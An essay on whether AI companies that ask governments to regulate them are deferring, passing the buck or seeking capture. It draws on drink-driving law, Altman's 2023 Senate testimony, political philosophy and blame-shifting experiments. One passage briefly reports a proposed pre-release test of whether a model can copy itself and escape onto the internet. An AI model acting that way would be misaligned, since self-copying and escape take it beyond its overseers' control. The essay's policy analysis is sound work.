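# When AI developers ask governments to define harms they do not define themselves

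## What a company hands over when it asks for a rule

Companies that build artificial intelligence often ask governments to regulate it. Their executives say that elected legislatures should decide what an AI system may say, what abilities it may have and whose values it should follow, because private firms have no mandate to decide these questions for everyone. The same companies leave some of these questions open in their own rules. People disagree about whether this reflects respect for democracy or a less admirable motive, and the disagreement is hard to settle when the request is as vague as "please regulate us". Any rule against a harm involves several decisions, and a company can ask a government to make one of them and keep the others for itself.

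### The four decisions in drink-driving law

These decisions are easy to tell apart in British drink-driving law because they are made in different places. In section 5 of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, Parliament made it an offence to drive with more alcohol in one's breath, blood or urine than "the prescribed limit". That section names a category of harm, drunk driving, but gives no number. Section 11 sets the threshold at 35 microgrammes of alcohol in 100 millilitres of breath, 80 milligrammes in 100 millilitres of blood, or 107 milligrammes in 100 millilitres of urine. Ministers in London and Edinburgh can each change the threshold for their own roads by regulation, without reopening the offence itself. The Scottish ministers did so in December 2014, so a driver can now be within the law on one side of the border and outside it on the other.

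Somebody then has to judge whether a particular driver is over the limit. At the roadside, a police officer does this with a breath test, using a type of device that a minister has approved. Under section 6A of the *Road Traffic Act 1988*, the result indicates only that the driver is likely to be over the limit. An officer who reasonably suspects from the test that the driver is over the limit may then act by arresting the driver without a warrant or holding them at the roadside for a further specimen. So there are four decisions: naming a category of harm, setting the threshold, judging whether a case crosses it, and acting on that judgment.

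In the United States, Congress chose the figure, 0.08 percent alcohol in the blood, and offered money to states that adopted it. Under the provision in GovInfo's *Safety incentives to prevent operation of motor vehicles by intoxicated persons*, a state qualifies for a grant if it has enacted and is enforcing a law at that level. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *Drunk Driving*, a report from the 1990s, prosecutors in a state with such a law do not have to prove that alcohol impaired the driver, because a reading at or above the figure takes the place of that proof. Without a figure, whoever judges the case has to set the threshold for each driver.

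People with money at stake know which of the four they care about. Irving (2026), in *Drink-drive limit cut is not the answer to safer roads*, an opinion piece for the pub trade's newspaper, argues that a lower limit would hurt rural pubs and that tougher enforcement and sanctions would do more for safety. She supports action against drunk driving but opposes changing the threshold. She may be right about the evidence, and her trade's interest does not show that she is wrong. But an industry can sincerely support a law against a harm and still fight a threshold that would lose it customers.

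Suppose a company has trained a model, the system that underlies a chatbot, that might help somebody make a biological weapon. The company could ask the legislature to outlaw such help but decide for itself how much help is too much. It could ask for an official threshold but run the tests itself. Or it could let a government laboratory run the tests but keep the decision whether to release the model. In each case, its executives could truthfully say they had asked for regulation.

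### What Sam Altman asked the Senate for

The best-known request of this kind came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT about six months earlier, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Axios' *AI leaders* reported that the industry's leaders were "practically begging the government to regulate them". In his written testimony, reproduced by AI Impacts (2023), Altman suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities".

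Altman was fairly specific about judgment and action when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for concrete reforms, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript of the hearing. He proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass set tests before release, for instance on whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone. This was a large offer, because an agency that can withdraw a licence can take a company's main product off the market.

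Senator Jon Ossoff pointed out that any law would have to define what it covered, and asked Altman to try. Altman described two methods. The easier one was to set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model, though he gave no figure and said the threshold would have to move as algorithms improved. He preferred to set it by capabilities, which he thought harder but more accurate. Any model that can do "x y and z" would need a licence, and he said it was "up to you all to decide" what x, y and z were. When Ossoff asked which capabilities he would propose, Altman said he would rather follow up later than answer off the cuff. Pressed again, he offered two: the ability to persuade or manipulate people, and the ability to help create novel biological agents.

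Altman called both of these thresholds, but they are categories, because neither sets a level the way the 80-milligramme alcohol limit does for drunk driving. In 2023 a chatbot could already influence a person's beliefs, and so can a leaflet, so a licensing rule based on influence would cover nearly everything or nearly nothing, depending on how much influence counts.

Altman probably had no number to give, and a hearing is a poor place to invent one. In June 2023 OpenAI told another part of the US government that it was still "exploring and building evaluations" for dangerous capabilities, according to the statements that AI Impacts collected. A limit is not much use before anyone can measure against it. Altman left the limit for Congress to define, but offered to send the senators a longer list of the things OpenAI thought important. One would want this help from the people who know the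 models best, but it is also how an industry comes to write its own rules. His written testimony proposed that a broad range of experts and organisations, presumably including OpenAI, develop the standards and keep them up to date.

Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licensing for models approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do, and that the models of the day did not need it. His written answers after the hearing likewise supported licences for "future generations" of models. That makes sense if the danger lies in future models, but it also meant that OpenAI was offering to seek permission for products it did not yet sell. The written answers also suggested that licensed companies could carry out risk assessments before release, which would give them a part in judging the risks.

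Another witness that day, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer Christina Montgomery, asked for nearly the reverse. She wanted the government to define which uses of AI are high-risk, and she wanted companies to assess the impact of their own systems and attest that they had done so. Hendrix's transcript includes both proposals. Axios's headline, "Please regulate us", fits both, but they differed in what they would have handed to the government. IBM's proposal would have left companies with much of the judgment, while OpenAI's would have given the government most of the judgment and all responsibility for acting, without specifying the threshold.

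Axios also reported that some in the industry feared early rules would lock in the current leaders, including OpenAI. Altman's answer was that the licensing scheme should exempt smaller companies, individual researchers and open-source projects (those that publish their models for anyone to use). Whether this works depends on where the threshold falls, which he had left open. His request had also changed by May 2025, when he returned to the Senate. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, with the emphasis now on American innovation and on avoiding "a silly mistake". People can change their minds in two years, but what a company says at one hearing is still weak evidence of what it will accept when a bill arrives.

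### Where companies already draw lines

In May 2023, OpenAI had many lines, or boundaries between what it allowed its product to do and what it did not. When Hirono asked what the company considered a harmful request, Altman listed violent content, content that encourages self-harm, and adult content. He added that adult content was not inherently harmful, but that OpenAI refused all of it because it could not reliably separate the harmless kind from the rest.

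The most important developers here are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was asking for rules on social media before chatbots were widely known. Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes Grok. Microsoft develops models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud service. These companies record the limits they set in three main kinds of document.

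A usage policy is a developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) that took effect in October 2025 banned the use of the company's services to develop, procure or use weapons, including conventional ones. OpenAI also judges whether customers have broken its rules and acts on violations. In its June 2023 comments, it described automated classifiers and human reviewers who look for violations, and penalties that range from a warning to a ban. The company therefore makes all four decisions. It revised the policy on 20 November 2026, and the summary in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) mentions approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses. Such a requirement makes the category public but leaves the threshold to be set when a customer applies.

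A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require. It covers what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI committed to stronger safeguards before releasing any model that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This is much closer to a threshold than the "novel biological agents" in Altman's testimony, because it specifies who receives the help and what they could make with it. OpenAI still judges how much help is "meaningful".

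The remaining kind of document is the model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and by what values. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic directed Claude generally not to volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. No legislature had asked for this, but Anthropic could hardly have waited for one to. On some questions, a company that declines to set a rule has still picked a result. Users ask Claude about abortion and immigration every day, and it will answer them in some way whether or not anyone has chosen how.

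The government body that comes up most often is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the United States. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became CAISI in June 2025. The government has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of the NIST page that lists its tasks. The centre tests models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers, and helps industry write voluntary standards. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, and MeriTalk later reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

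NIST lists no power for CAISI to license a model or stop a release, so CAISI shares in the judgment but has none of the powers to act that Altman proposed in 2023. It also promotes American technology as well as examining it, since its tasks include guarding that technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Handing judgment to another body is useful only to the extent that the body is independent. In November 2026 PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

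### Three readings of the request

A company that asks a government to decide may be deferring to it, which means leaving the decision to someone with a better claim to make it and accepting the result. It may be buck-passing, which means handing over the blame for a decision it could make itself or still makes. Or the request may be a step toward regulatory capture, in which an industry's efforts shift regulation from serving the public interest to serving the industry's own.

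One company can fit all of these descriptions at once. Its executives might sincerely believe that Congress should set the licensing threshold, yet sell their models with no limit of their own, blame Congress when something goes wrong, and lobby for a threshold that only their rivals would find expensive. Altman's testimony is mixed. The revocable licence looks like deference, but the offer to supply the list of dangerous capabilities is at least an opening for capture. "Up to you all to decide" could be an attempt to shift responsibility to Congress, but he also told the senators that companies have their own responsibility "no matter what Congress does".

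AI companies publish long documents that are largely about defining harm, so the general complaint, sometimes made by critics, that they refuse to define it is false. The complaint has to be checked harm by harm and decision by decision. In May 2023, OpenAI wrote that individual countries should define what an AI is allowed to say. That same month, Altman could tell a senator, without notice, which kinds of content ChatGPT refused. OpenAI believed that the question belonged to governments but was already answering it, as it more or less had to with a product in use. The complaint would therefore have been wrong about adult content, though fair about the licensing threshold.

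## The case for letting elected governments decide

OpenAI's view that individual countries should define what an AI may say rests on an argument about democracy. Philosophers and lawyers have worked out most of its steps, and it applies to dangerous capabilities as well as to speech. It goes roughly as follows:

- Risk premise: A decision about how much harm from AI is acceptable puts risks on people who have not agreed to bear them.
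- Disagreement premise: Such a decision rests on values about which reasonable people disagree.
- Contestation premise: A decision of this kind is legitimate only if the people who bear the risk can contest it and get it changed.
- Comparison premise: Elected governments give people the means to do this, and companies do not.
- Conclusion: Companies should leave these decisions to elected governments.

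*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) uses "legitimate" in a sociological sense, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe its holders exercise it rightfully. Political philosophers more often mean that the holders really do have the right, whatever people believe, and the argument above is about that right. Abiri points out that social media gave people far more ways to speak and organise, but the public came to doubt that a handful of firms should set the rules. This is good evidence that a useful product does not win acceptance for its maker's power, but it does not settle whether the firms had a right to that power.

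The free-market economist Milton Friedman made an early version of this argument in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). The essay is remembered for its claim that the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits, but much of it is about who gets to make public decisions. Friedman argued that an executive who spends the company's money on a social goal, such as cutting pollution further than the law requires, is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or workers and choosing how to spend the proceeds. The executive becomes "simultaneously legislator, executive and jurist" without having been elected. Friedman concluded that if executives are to be civil servants, they should be selected through a political process.

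In the same essay, Friedman warned of the "iron fist of Government bureaucrats" and wanted markets to settle most questions, so his support for the argument is conditional. He thought that if somebody has to make a trade-off on everyone's behalf, it should be somebody the public can vote out. He was also writing mainly about executives who do good with other people's money. The harder question about AI is what a company may do to outsiders while making money, and Friedman said only that the company must follow the law and "ethical custom".

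### Who bears the risk, and who disagrees

Users' acceptance of the terms of service may not be enough to answer the risk premise. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, gives two reasons. One person's consent cannot cover harms to somebody else, and consent justifies little when a person has no reasonable alternative. An engineered virus, for example, could kill people who have never used a chatbot. The premise is much weaker where only the user is at risk, as when an adult asks for a sexually explicit story, so a company can rely more on the user's own choice in those cases.

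Whether the company is allowing something or refusing it also matters. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine a personal assistant whose makers built it not to buy meat. The makers have imposed their values on the user, but a user who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the butcher is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. The refusal would amount to coercion only if that assistant became the standard way to shop.

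A company does not normally need a public mandate to be stricter than the law. Friedman would object that shareholders pay for the lost sales, though he accepted that owners may spend their own money on aims other than profit. But the freedom to be strict is limited because there are few frontier developers. If all of them refuse the same request, the user has nowhere else to go. Their shared refusal then begins to work like a law, and the public has a claim to a say in it.

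The disagreement premise holds even for harms that almost everyone condemns, because people still disagree about the threshold for refusing help. Hardly anybody defends helping a stranger to make nerve gas, but an explanation of toxic chemistry that might help a poisoner also helps students and doctors, and somebody has to decide how many of them to turn away. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, argues that even a developer who had found the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone of it by evidence and reason. Building that theory into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reasonably reject it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise holds that weighing the claims of users, developers and society requires principles with "the right kind of public support and endorsement".

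Steingrüber and Baum discuss a technical way around this. A developer that is unsure which moral view is right could give each view a weight, score each option by how good it is on each view, multiply each score by the view's weight, and add up the results. The total is the option's "expected choiceworthiness". The developer then picks the option with the highest total, with no need for a vote.

The problem is that the developer chooses the weights. Suppose that answering detailed questions about viruses scores +10 on a view that prizes open knowledge and −20 on a view that prizes caution, while refusing scores zero on both. A developer who puts 70 percent of the weight on openness gets 7 − 6 = +1 and answers the questions. A developer who puts 60 percent on openness gets 6 − 8 = −2 and refuses. Gabriel notes that people who use such a method still have to justify their conclusions to others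 who would weight the views differently. The calculation makes a developer's reasoning more orderly, but it gives those others no reason to accept the answer.

Voting has a similar problem, as Steingrüber and Baum also point out. The rules of any democratic procedure rest on values that somebody might reject, such as equality between voters, and what everyone can agree on may be too little to base any regulation on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), democratic theorists defend voting as a way to settle on common action that treats people as equals while they go on disagreeing. This is a fair reply to the worry that people agree on too little, but it still assumes that people ought to treat one another as equals. A company that says it respects democracy has already accepted that assumption.

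### Companies know more than regulators

An AI company usually understands its models better than any legislator does, and some philosophers would say that this gives it a claim to decide. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It says that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to them by obeying the first person's directives than by working things out alone. This kind of authority is piecemeal, so a government might have it over air traffic but not medicine, and a company might have it over a question that only its engineers understand.

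Other philosophers think this gives experts too much authority. The encyclopedia retells Stephen Darwall's example of a financial adviser whose client would be richer for following every instruction. The client may be foolish to ignore the adviser, but the adviser has no standing to demand obedience. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that Raz's account cannot explain why democratic decisions in particular should bind people. Lazar rejects the idea that competence is enough. He judges power by what it is used for, how it is used and who holds it, and even a wise, kind dictator fails the last test.

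Raz's account supports the companies less than it seems to. He thought the ability to secure coordination was a major source of political authority, perhaps the main one, and a law can make all developers hold back their models, while a developer can hold back only its own. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises a further condition in the theory, that people must be able to know whether an authority is legitimate before they are justified in following it. The condition may be too demanding in general, but it would be especially hard for an AI company to meet, because the company itself holds most of the evidence about its competence.

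Developers' knowledge is more relevant to some of the four decisions than to others. A toxicologist can tell Parliament how much likelier a crash becomes as a driver's blood alcohol rises, and an engineer can build the device that measures it, but neither has any special insight into how much extra danger on the roads people should accept so that drivers can have a drink after work. Similarly, a developer's knowledge matters a great deal in judging whether a model really helps a novice to make a weapon. It also matters in setting the threshold, because legislators need to know what a given limit would prevent and what people would have to give up. But training models does not teach anyone how much risk the public should run. Friedman made much the same point about executives who held down prices to fight inflation, saying that nothing about how they got their jobs made them experts on inflation.

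The knowledge objection is therefore a good reason for a company to tell the government what it knows and to run tests for as long as nobody else can, but a poor reason for the company to choose the level of risk.

### Governments that are partisan, unjust or foreign

Some companies let people contest their decisions. Meta has an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews its content decisions and publishes reasoned opinions. Abiri grants that such procedures can make a company's use of power less arbitrary, but they do not justify its having that power. People whom a product endangers may be neither customers, who can leave, nor shareholders, who can vote.

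The other half of the comparison premise, about governments, is shakier. An elected government may want a chatbot to flatter the ruling party, or may write rules to punish a company whose executives backed the opposition. Democratic theory does not require companies to comply with every such demand. According to the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the elected assembly has authority in its own right because it pools the equal claims of all citizens, while the executive branch has authority only as an instrument for carrying out and limiting what the assembly decides. A statute that legislators passed after open debate therefore has a much stronger claim on a company than an official's demand, a difference that mattered in Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Most theorists of this kind also hold that laws that destroy basic equality among citizens have no authority.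 A law that stopped chatbots from discussing the opposition's programme would damage the means of contesting that law.

Somebody has to judge when a law has gone that far, and a company that does so is using private judgment again. This is unavoidable, since anyone subject to a law can face the same question. How the company resists is therefore important. Other people can see what it is doing and argue back if it sues, publishes its objections or leaves the country, but not if it quietly builds a product that evades the law.

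Users abroad pose a deeper problem. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, complains that Claude operates in dozens of countries with values chosen by a team in San Francisco. Moving the decision to Washington would not help a user in Nairobi, who has no vote there. Gabriel considers having AI follow the principles of justice of the society it operates in, but thinks this works only up to a point. He argues that some societies support oppressive practices, and that governing a territory cannot by itself confer the right to decide how AI is used there. He looks to human rights for a common minimum, but admits that the most widely accepted rights are those that prohibit conduct, and these give little guidance about what an AI should do.

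For content, then, it seems reasonable for a company to defer to each country's elected legislature, as long as the law stays above that floor. Dangers that cross borders are harder to assign to one legislature. An American limit on help with pathogens would affect people in Indonesia, who have no vote on it, protecting them if it is strict and exposing them if it is lax. The comparison premise holds only to a degree here, because some of the people at risk can contest an American law, while none of them can vote out a chief executive. Since a company may be stricter than the law, it can also take account of people who have no vote.

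### The duty to set an interim line

The conclusion still does not quite follow, because a company can leave a decision to a government only if the government makes one. Legislatures take years to act, and many never address the question. Meanwhile, the default behaviour of a product on sale already amounts to a decision about what is acceptable, as with Claude's answers about abortion.

Friedman anticipated the complaint that some problems are too urgent to wait for politics. He replied that people who say this have failed to persuade a majority and want to get by undemocratic means what they could not get democratically. That is a good reply when a legislature has voted a proposal down, but much weaker when the legislature has never considered the issue, because then no majority has rejected anything. Friedman's executive could also stay neutral by running the business as before. The maker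 of a new kind of product has no earlier practice to continue, and selling it without limits would expose strangers to risks that no voter has approved.

The philosopher Joseph Heath gives a reason to act that does not depend on executives being public-spirited. He defends the pursuit of profit because competitive markets, under the right conditions, are efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Those conditions fail when a seller's costs fall on outsiders, or when the seller knows much more than everyone else. *What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2022), which is critical of Heath, sums up his ethics as "Do not exploit market failures". *The Implicit Morality of the Market and Joseph Heath's Market Failures Approach* (2019), another critique, describes it as regulation plus "beyond-compliance norms". For Heath, a gap in the rules does not entitle a firm to profit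 from harm that a good rule would have prevented. One can accept this without accepting the rest of his theory, and Friedman's own appeal to ethical custom partly supports it.

So the company has a duty to set its own limit until a public rule exists. Although Lazar worries about private power, he makes a similar point about digital life in general, arguing that if companies do not fill the vacuum responsibly, nobody else will in the near future.

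On this argument, putting risk on people who have not agreed to it requires public approval. Until that approval comes, a company should lean towards limits that put less of this risk on others, especially where the harm would be irreversible. Caution can also harm people, such as a researcher whose honest question goes unanswered. But the researcher can usually look elsewhere or complain to a legislator, while people killed in an epidemic have no recourse. The limits can be less strict where the risk falls mainly on the user.

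A line meant to be temporary can also stay in place too long. Abiri calls Anthropic's constitution a "placeholder" for public institutions that do not yet exist, and worries that people will mistake it for the real thing. The more thorough a company's document is, the more it seems to settle questions that should stay open. A vaguer document would be a poor remedy, because users and legislators could not tell what the company allows. It is better for the company to draw the line precisely and say publicly that it is temporary.

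### Five conditions for legitimate deference

If this is right, a company that asks a government to decide is deferring legitimately when it meets five conditions:

1. It sets an interim line.
2. It discloses what it knows.
3. It says what rule it would favour.
4. It really gives up the decision it says it is giving up.
5. It accepts an unwelcome answer, contesting it only by open and lawful means.

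Disclosure belongs on the list because legislators need to know what they are authorising. Lazar compares authorising power to giving consent, which is of doubtful worth when the person giving it does not know what they are agreeing to. Legislators who set a threshold without seeing the test results are in a similar position. Some results would help attackers if a company published them, and Lazar's treatment of military secrets suggests how to handle these. The armed forces need not explain themselves to the enemy, but they do owe the public's representatives an explanation in a secure setting.

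An AI company can defer to elected governments and still say publicly which rule it favours. With billions of dollars at stake, it has a preference whether or not it announces one, and a preference it keeps quiet will tend to reach legislators through lobbyists. Rivals and critics can compare a published proposal with the company's interests and attack it. The two broad capabilities that Altman named in 2023 gave them little to attack. Busy legislators may simply copy a company's proposal, so the company should also say what it stands to gain.

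In *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, Owens quotes Raz's remark that authority "removes the decision from one person to another". A company does not have to hand over all four decisions, as long as it says which ones it is keeping. But it may not announce that the government now decides and then ensure that its own choice still settles the outcome.

The duty to accept an unwelcome answer comes from democratic theory. A citizen who disrupts a fair decision because she lost claims a right to override everyone else's equal say, and so does a company that does the same. But those who lose may still object, so a company may testify against a bill, publish its reasons and go to court. Heath is stricter. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Morality, Competition, and the Firm*, his list of imperatives includes not opposing regulation that aims to correct market imperfections. That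 seems to ask too much, since whether a bill would correct anything is often disputed. If the government decides not to make a rule, a company may keep its own stricter limit, for the same reason that it could be stricter than the law in the first place.

### Two invented cases

Imagine a developer called Tarn. Its new model can break into the controls of 12 out of 100 simulated water plants without expert help. An older model, already on sale, can break into 3. No law sets a limit, so Tarn asks the legislature to choose one and to have a government laboratory do the testing. In the meantime, it adopts its own limit of 5, which it says will lapse when a public limit takes effect, and keeps the new model off the market. It publishes both scores and explains the methods of attack to a legislative committee in private. It says it would like the legal limit to be 5 too, and admits that this would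 protect sales of its older model while blocking a rival's model.

The legislature chooses 2. Tarn argues against the figure at public hearings and loses, then challenges the law in court and loses again. Tarn stops selling the older model, and its chief executive keeps telling interviewers that 2 is too low. Tarn has met all five conditions. Its proposal was self-interested, but the legislators knew that and were free to choose a different number, which they did.

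In a variant of this case, Tarn's published proposal also asks that each developer pick the 100 simulated plants on which the laboratory tests its models, and the legislature agrees. Tarn picks plants with newer security, and the older model stays on sale because it breaks into only 1 of them. Tarn has hidden nothing, since anyone can read the list of plants and the earlier score of 3. It also kept to its interim line, said what it wanted and obeyed the law. But it had said that it was handing the judgment to the government, and whoever picks the plants largely determines which models pass. If Tarn had asked only for a threshold and said that it would keep control of the tests, it would have met this condition as well, though the legislators might have thought less of the offer.

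## Buck-passing and how to recognise it

Suppose Tarn had asked the legislature to choose a limit, but had set no interim limit and had put its new model on sale while it waited. A year later, somebody uses the model to shut down a real water plant, and Tarn's chief executive tells reporters that the company pleaded for regulation and the politicians did nothing. That may well be true, but Tarn could have kept the model off the market.

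A company passes the buck when it could make a decision itself, or already makes it in practice, but presents somebody else as responsible for the result. A company that defers hands over the blame along with the decision, whereas one that passes the buck tries to shift the blame without handing over the decision. A company might honestly leave the threshold to Congress and still pass the buck on judging whether particular cases meet it.

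Most of the disagreement is about what a company could do itself. No company can license its rivals, so Altman was not passing the buck when he asked Congress for an agency to do it. But a company can nearly always limit its own product, and the dispute is then over whether it would lose too much by doing so.

### Why people avoid blame

Political scientists studied buck-passing in politicians first. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, Weaver (1986) argued that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. Passing the buck is one of the strategies he lists, along with keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and jumping on the bandwagon. He also noticed that politicians will give up the power to decide even when using it could earn them credit.

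AI executives have a similar incentive to avoid blame. A company gets little praise when its chatbot answers a million chemistry questions harmlessly, but one answer that helps a poisoner is national news. Legislators want to avoid blame too. The economists Bartling and Fischbacher recount Morris Fiorina's argument that legislators give agencies general mandates partly to disguise their own responsibility for what follows. A company could therefore keep its product on sale while it leaves a threshold to the legislature, which leaves it to an agency, which asks the industry for advice.

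In *The Blame Game*, Hood sorts blame avoidance by whether it happens in what officials say, how they design their organisations, or the routines their staff follow. AI companies can avoid blame in all three ways. An executive can blame Congress in an interview, a company can write contracts that make customers responsible for judging whether a use is harmful, or it can adopt a legality standard, a policy of allowing whatever the law does not forbid. An employee who approves a request under that policy seems only to have looked up the law, but someone at the company chose to make the law the only test.

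Hood thinks the blame game can do some good, because blaming can help establish who is responsible. After the attack on the water plant, the quarrel between Tarn and the legislature might be the first time anybody asks who could have prevented it.

### Experiments on delegation and blame

Economists can test whether handing over a decision shifts the blame. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four to divide 20 points, each worth three Swiss francs. One player, the dictator, could either give everyone 5 points or give 9 each to themselves and a second player and 1 each to the two receivers. In some sessions the dictator could instead delegate the choice to the second player, who stood to gain just as much from the unfair split and could not refuse to choose. One receiver, picked at random, could then spend 1 point to take away up to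 7 points from the other players, in any combination.

The receivers took these amounts on average:

| What happened | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose the unfair split | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose the unfair split | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose the fair split | 0.24 | 0.20 |
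| The dictator chose the fair split | 0.19 | 0.15 |

Delegating cut the dictator's punishment for an unfair result by about 70 percent. It was also the most profitable choice, earning dictators 5.93 points on average, against 4.80 for choosing fairly and 4.73 for choosing unfairly. Dictators seem to have anticipated this, since 56 percent of them delegated when receivers could punish, compared with 17 percent when receivers could not.

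Bartling and Fischbacher also tested a variant in which dictators could delegate to a computerised die with a 40 percent chance of picking the unfair split. When the die picked that split, dictators who had delegated lost 2.98 points, more than if they had delegated to a person but less than the 4.64 they lost by choosing the unfair split themselves. In another variant, dictators could get the unfair split only by delegating. This ought to have made delegation look suspicious, but they still lost only 1.53 points. When students played ten rounds in changing groups, receivers did not learn to punish delegation more, and dictators learned to delegate more often, going from 53 percent of the time in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

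To explain who got the blame, Bartling and Fischbacher measured how much each player had raised the probability of the unfair result. In the variant where the dictator can only be fair or delegate, if 60 percent of dictators delegate and 40 percent of second players then choose unfairly, the chance of an unfair result starts at 24 percent. Delegating raises it to 40 percent, and the second player's unfair choice raises it to 100 percent. The dictator has added 16 of the 76 percentage points, and so bears 21 percent of the responsibility. If 90 percent of second players chose unfairly, the dictator would add 36 of 46 points and bear 78 percent. By this measure, a company that leaves a decision to a legislature it expects to do nothing keeps most of the responsibility for the harm.

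The measure predicted punishment better than measures based on unequal outcomes or unkind intentions, but people do not always punish as it predicts. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a game in which the second player could choose only between two unfair results. Delegating made unfairness certain, so the measure would put all the responsibility on the dictator. Yet dictators who delegated were punished less than those who chose an unfair result directly, and the powerless second player was punished more when the dictator delegated.

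Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a smaller shift in a game where the go-between might have nothing to decide. The first player could split $10 with a receiver who had nothing, or sell the right to split it to a buyer for between $5 and $10. The buyer could not refuse and had to keep at least the purchase price out of the $10, so a sale at $10 left the receiver with nothing, as did the first player keeping all the money. An observer could then cut the first player's earnings by any amount at no cost. Observers took away $5.22 on average when the first player kept the $10 and $4.30 when the first player sold at that price, about 18 percent less. In a variant about taking money from the receiver, using a third party made no significant difference.

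People may also shift responsibility in their own minds. *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three experiments in which players repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often close to nothing. These were dictator games, in which the recipient cannot punish the other player, so fear of punishment does not explain the result. As Bartling and Fischbacher summarise it, the dictator feels less responsible and the agent feels like someone carrying out orders. A company could reach a similar state without any cynicism if its executives thought Congress was responsible for safety and its engineers thought the executives were.

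### From students to firms and governments

These experiments are better evidence that delegation can shift blame than of how much blame an AI company could shift. The players were anonymous and the stakes were small. Everyone in the Zurich game knew the rules, and the receivers knew who had chosen, while the public often doesn't know who set a chatbot's limits. The second player also had to decide at once, so nobody could delegate the choice and collect the 9 points while waiting for an answer. But a legislature can put a bill aside for years while the company keeps earning money from the product.

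Some signs suggest that the effect exists outside the laboratory. According to *Lucas Coffman*, the IGC's profile of the economist, people think less badly of a firm that hires an outsider to do its firing, and blame Apple less for what happens in factories it does not run. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consultancy that promotes interim executives partly by saying they can make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent leadership starts with a clean reputation. Companies presumably pay for this because they expect it to work.

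But blaming others can backfire when people notice it. In the experiment in *Shifting Blame?* (2018), receivers punished more when a spokesperson delivered the bad news. Spokespersons tended to express regret, while decision makers explained why the decision was necessary, and receivers seem to have taken the regret as an attempt to shift blame. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, found that elected executives do better in a crisis by accepting responsibility than by deflecting it, because citizens then think better of them as leaders. People may recognise blame-shifting more easily in a statement than in an arrangement that assigns the decision to somebody else. If so, Tarn's chief executive would gain little from the interview, and more from a contract that made each customer responsible for judging what was safe.

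### When a company cannot afford to act alone

A company might honestly say that it would accept a limit if its rivals had to accept it too, but that it would lose too much by going first. This is a collective action problem, in which each company does better by ignoring the limit, whatever the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all accepted it. Anthropic has made this kind of argument about dangerous capabilities.

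Imagine that Tarn has one rival, Corrie, and that each can keep or drop a limit on helping people break into water plants. The table gives their yearly profits in millions of dollars. They earn less when both drop the limit than when both keep it, because attacks frighten customers away from the whole industry.

| | Corrie keeps the limit | Corrie drops the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Tarn keeps the limit** | Tarn 8, Corrie 8 | Tarn 2, Corrie 10 |
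| **Tarn drops the limit** | Tarn 10, Corrie 2 | Tarn 5, Corrie 5 |

If Corrie keeps the limit, Tarn earns 10 by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If Corrie drops the limit, Tarn earns 5 by dropping it too and 2 by keeping it. Tarn therefore earns more by dropping the limit in either case, and so does Corrie. Both drop it and earn 5 each, although they would earn 8 each if both kept it.

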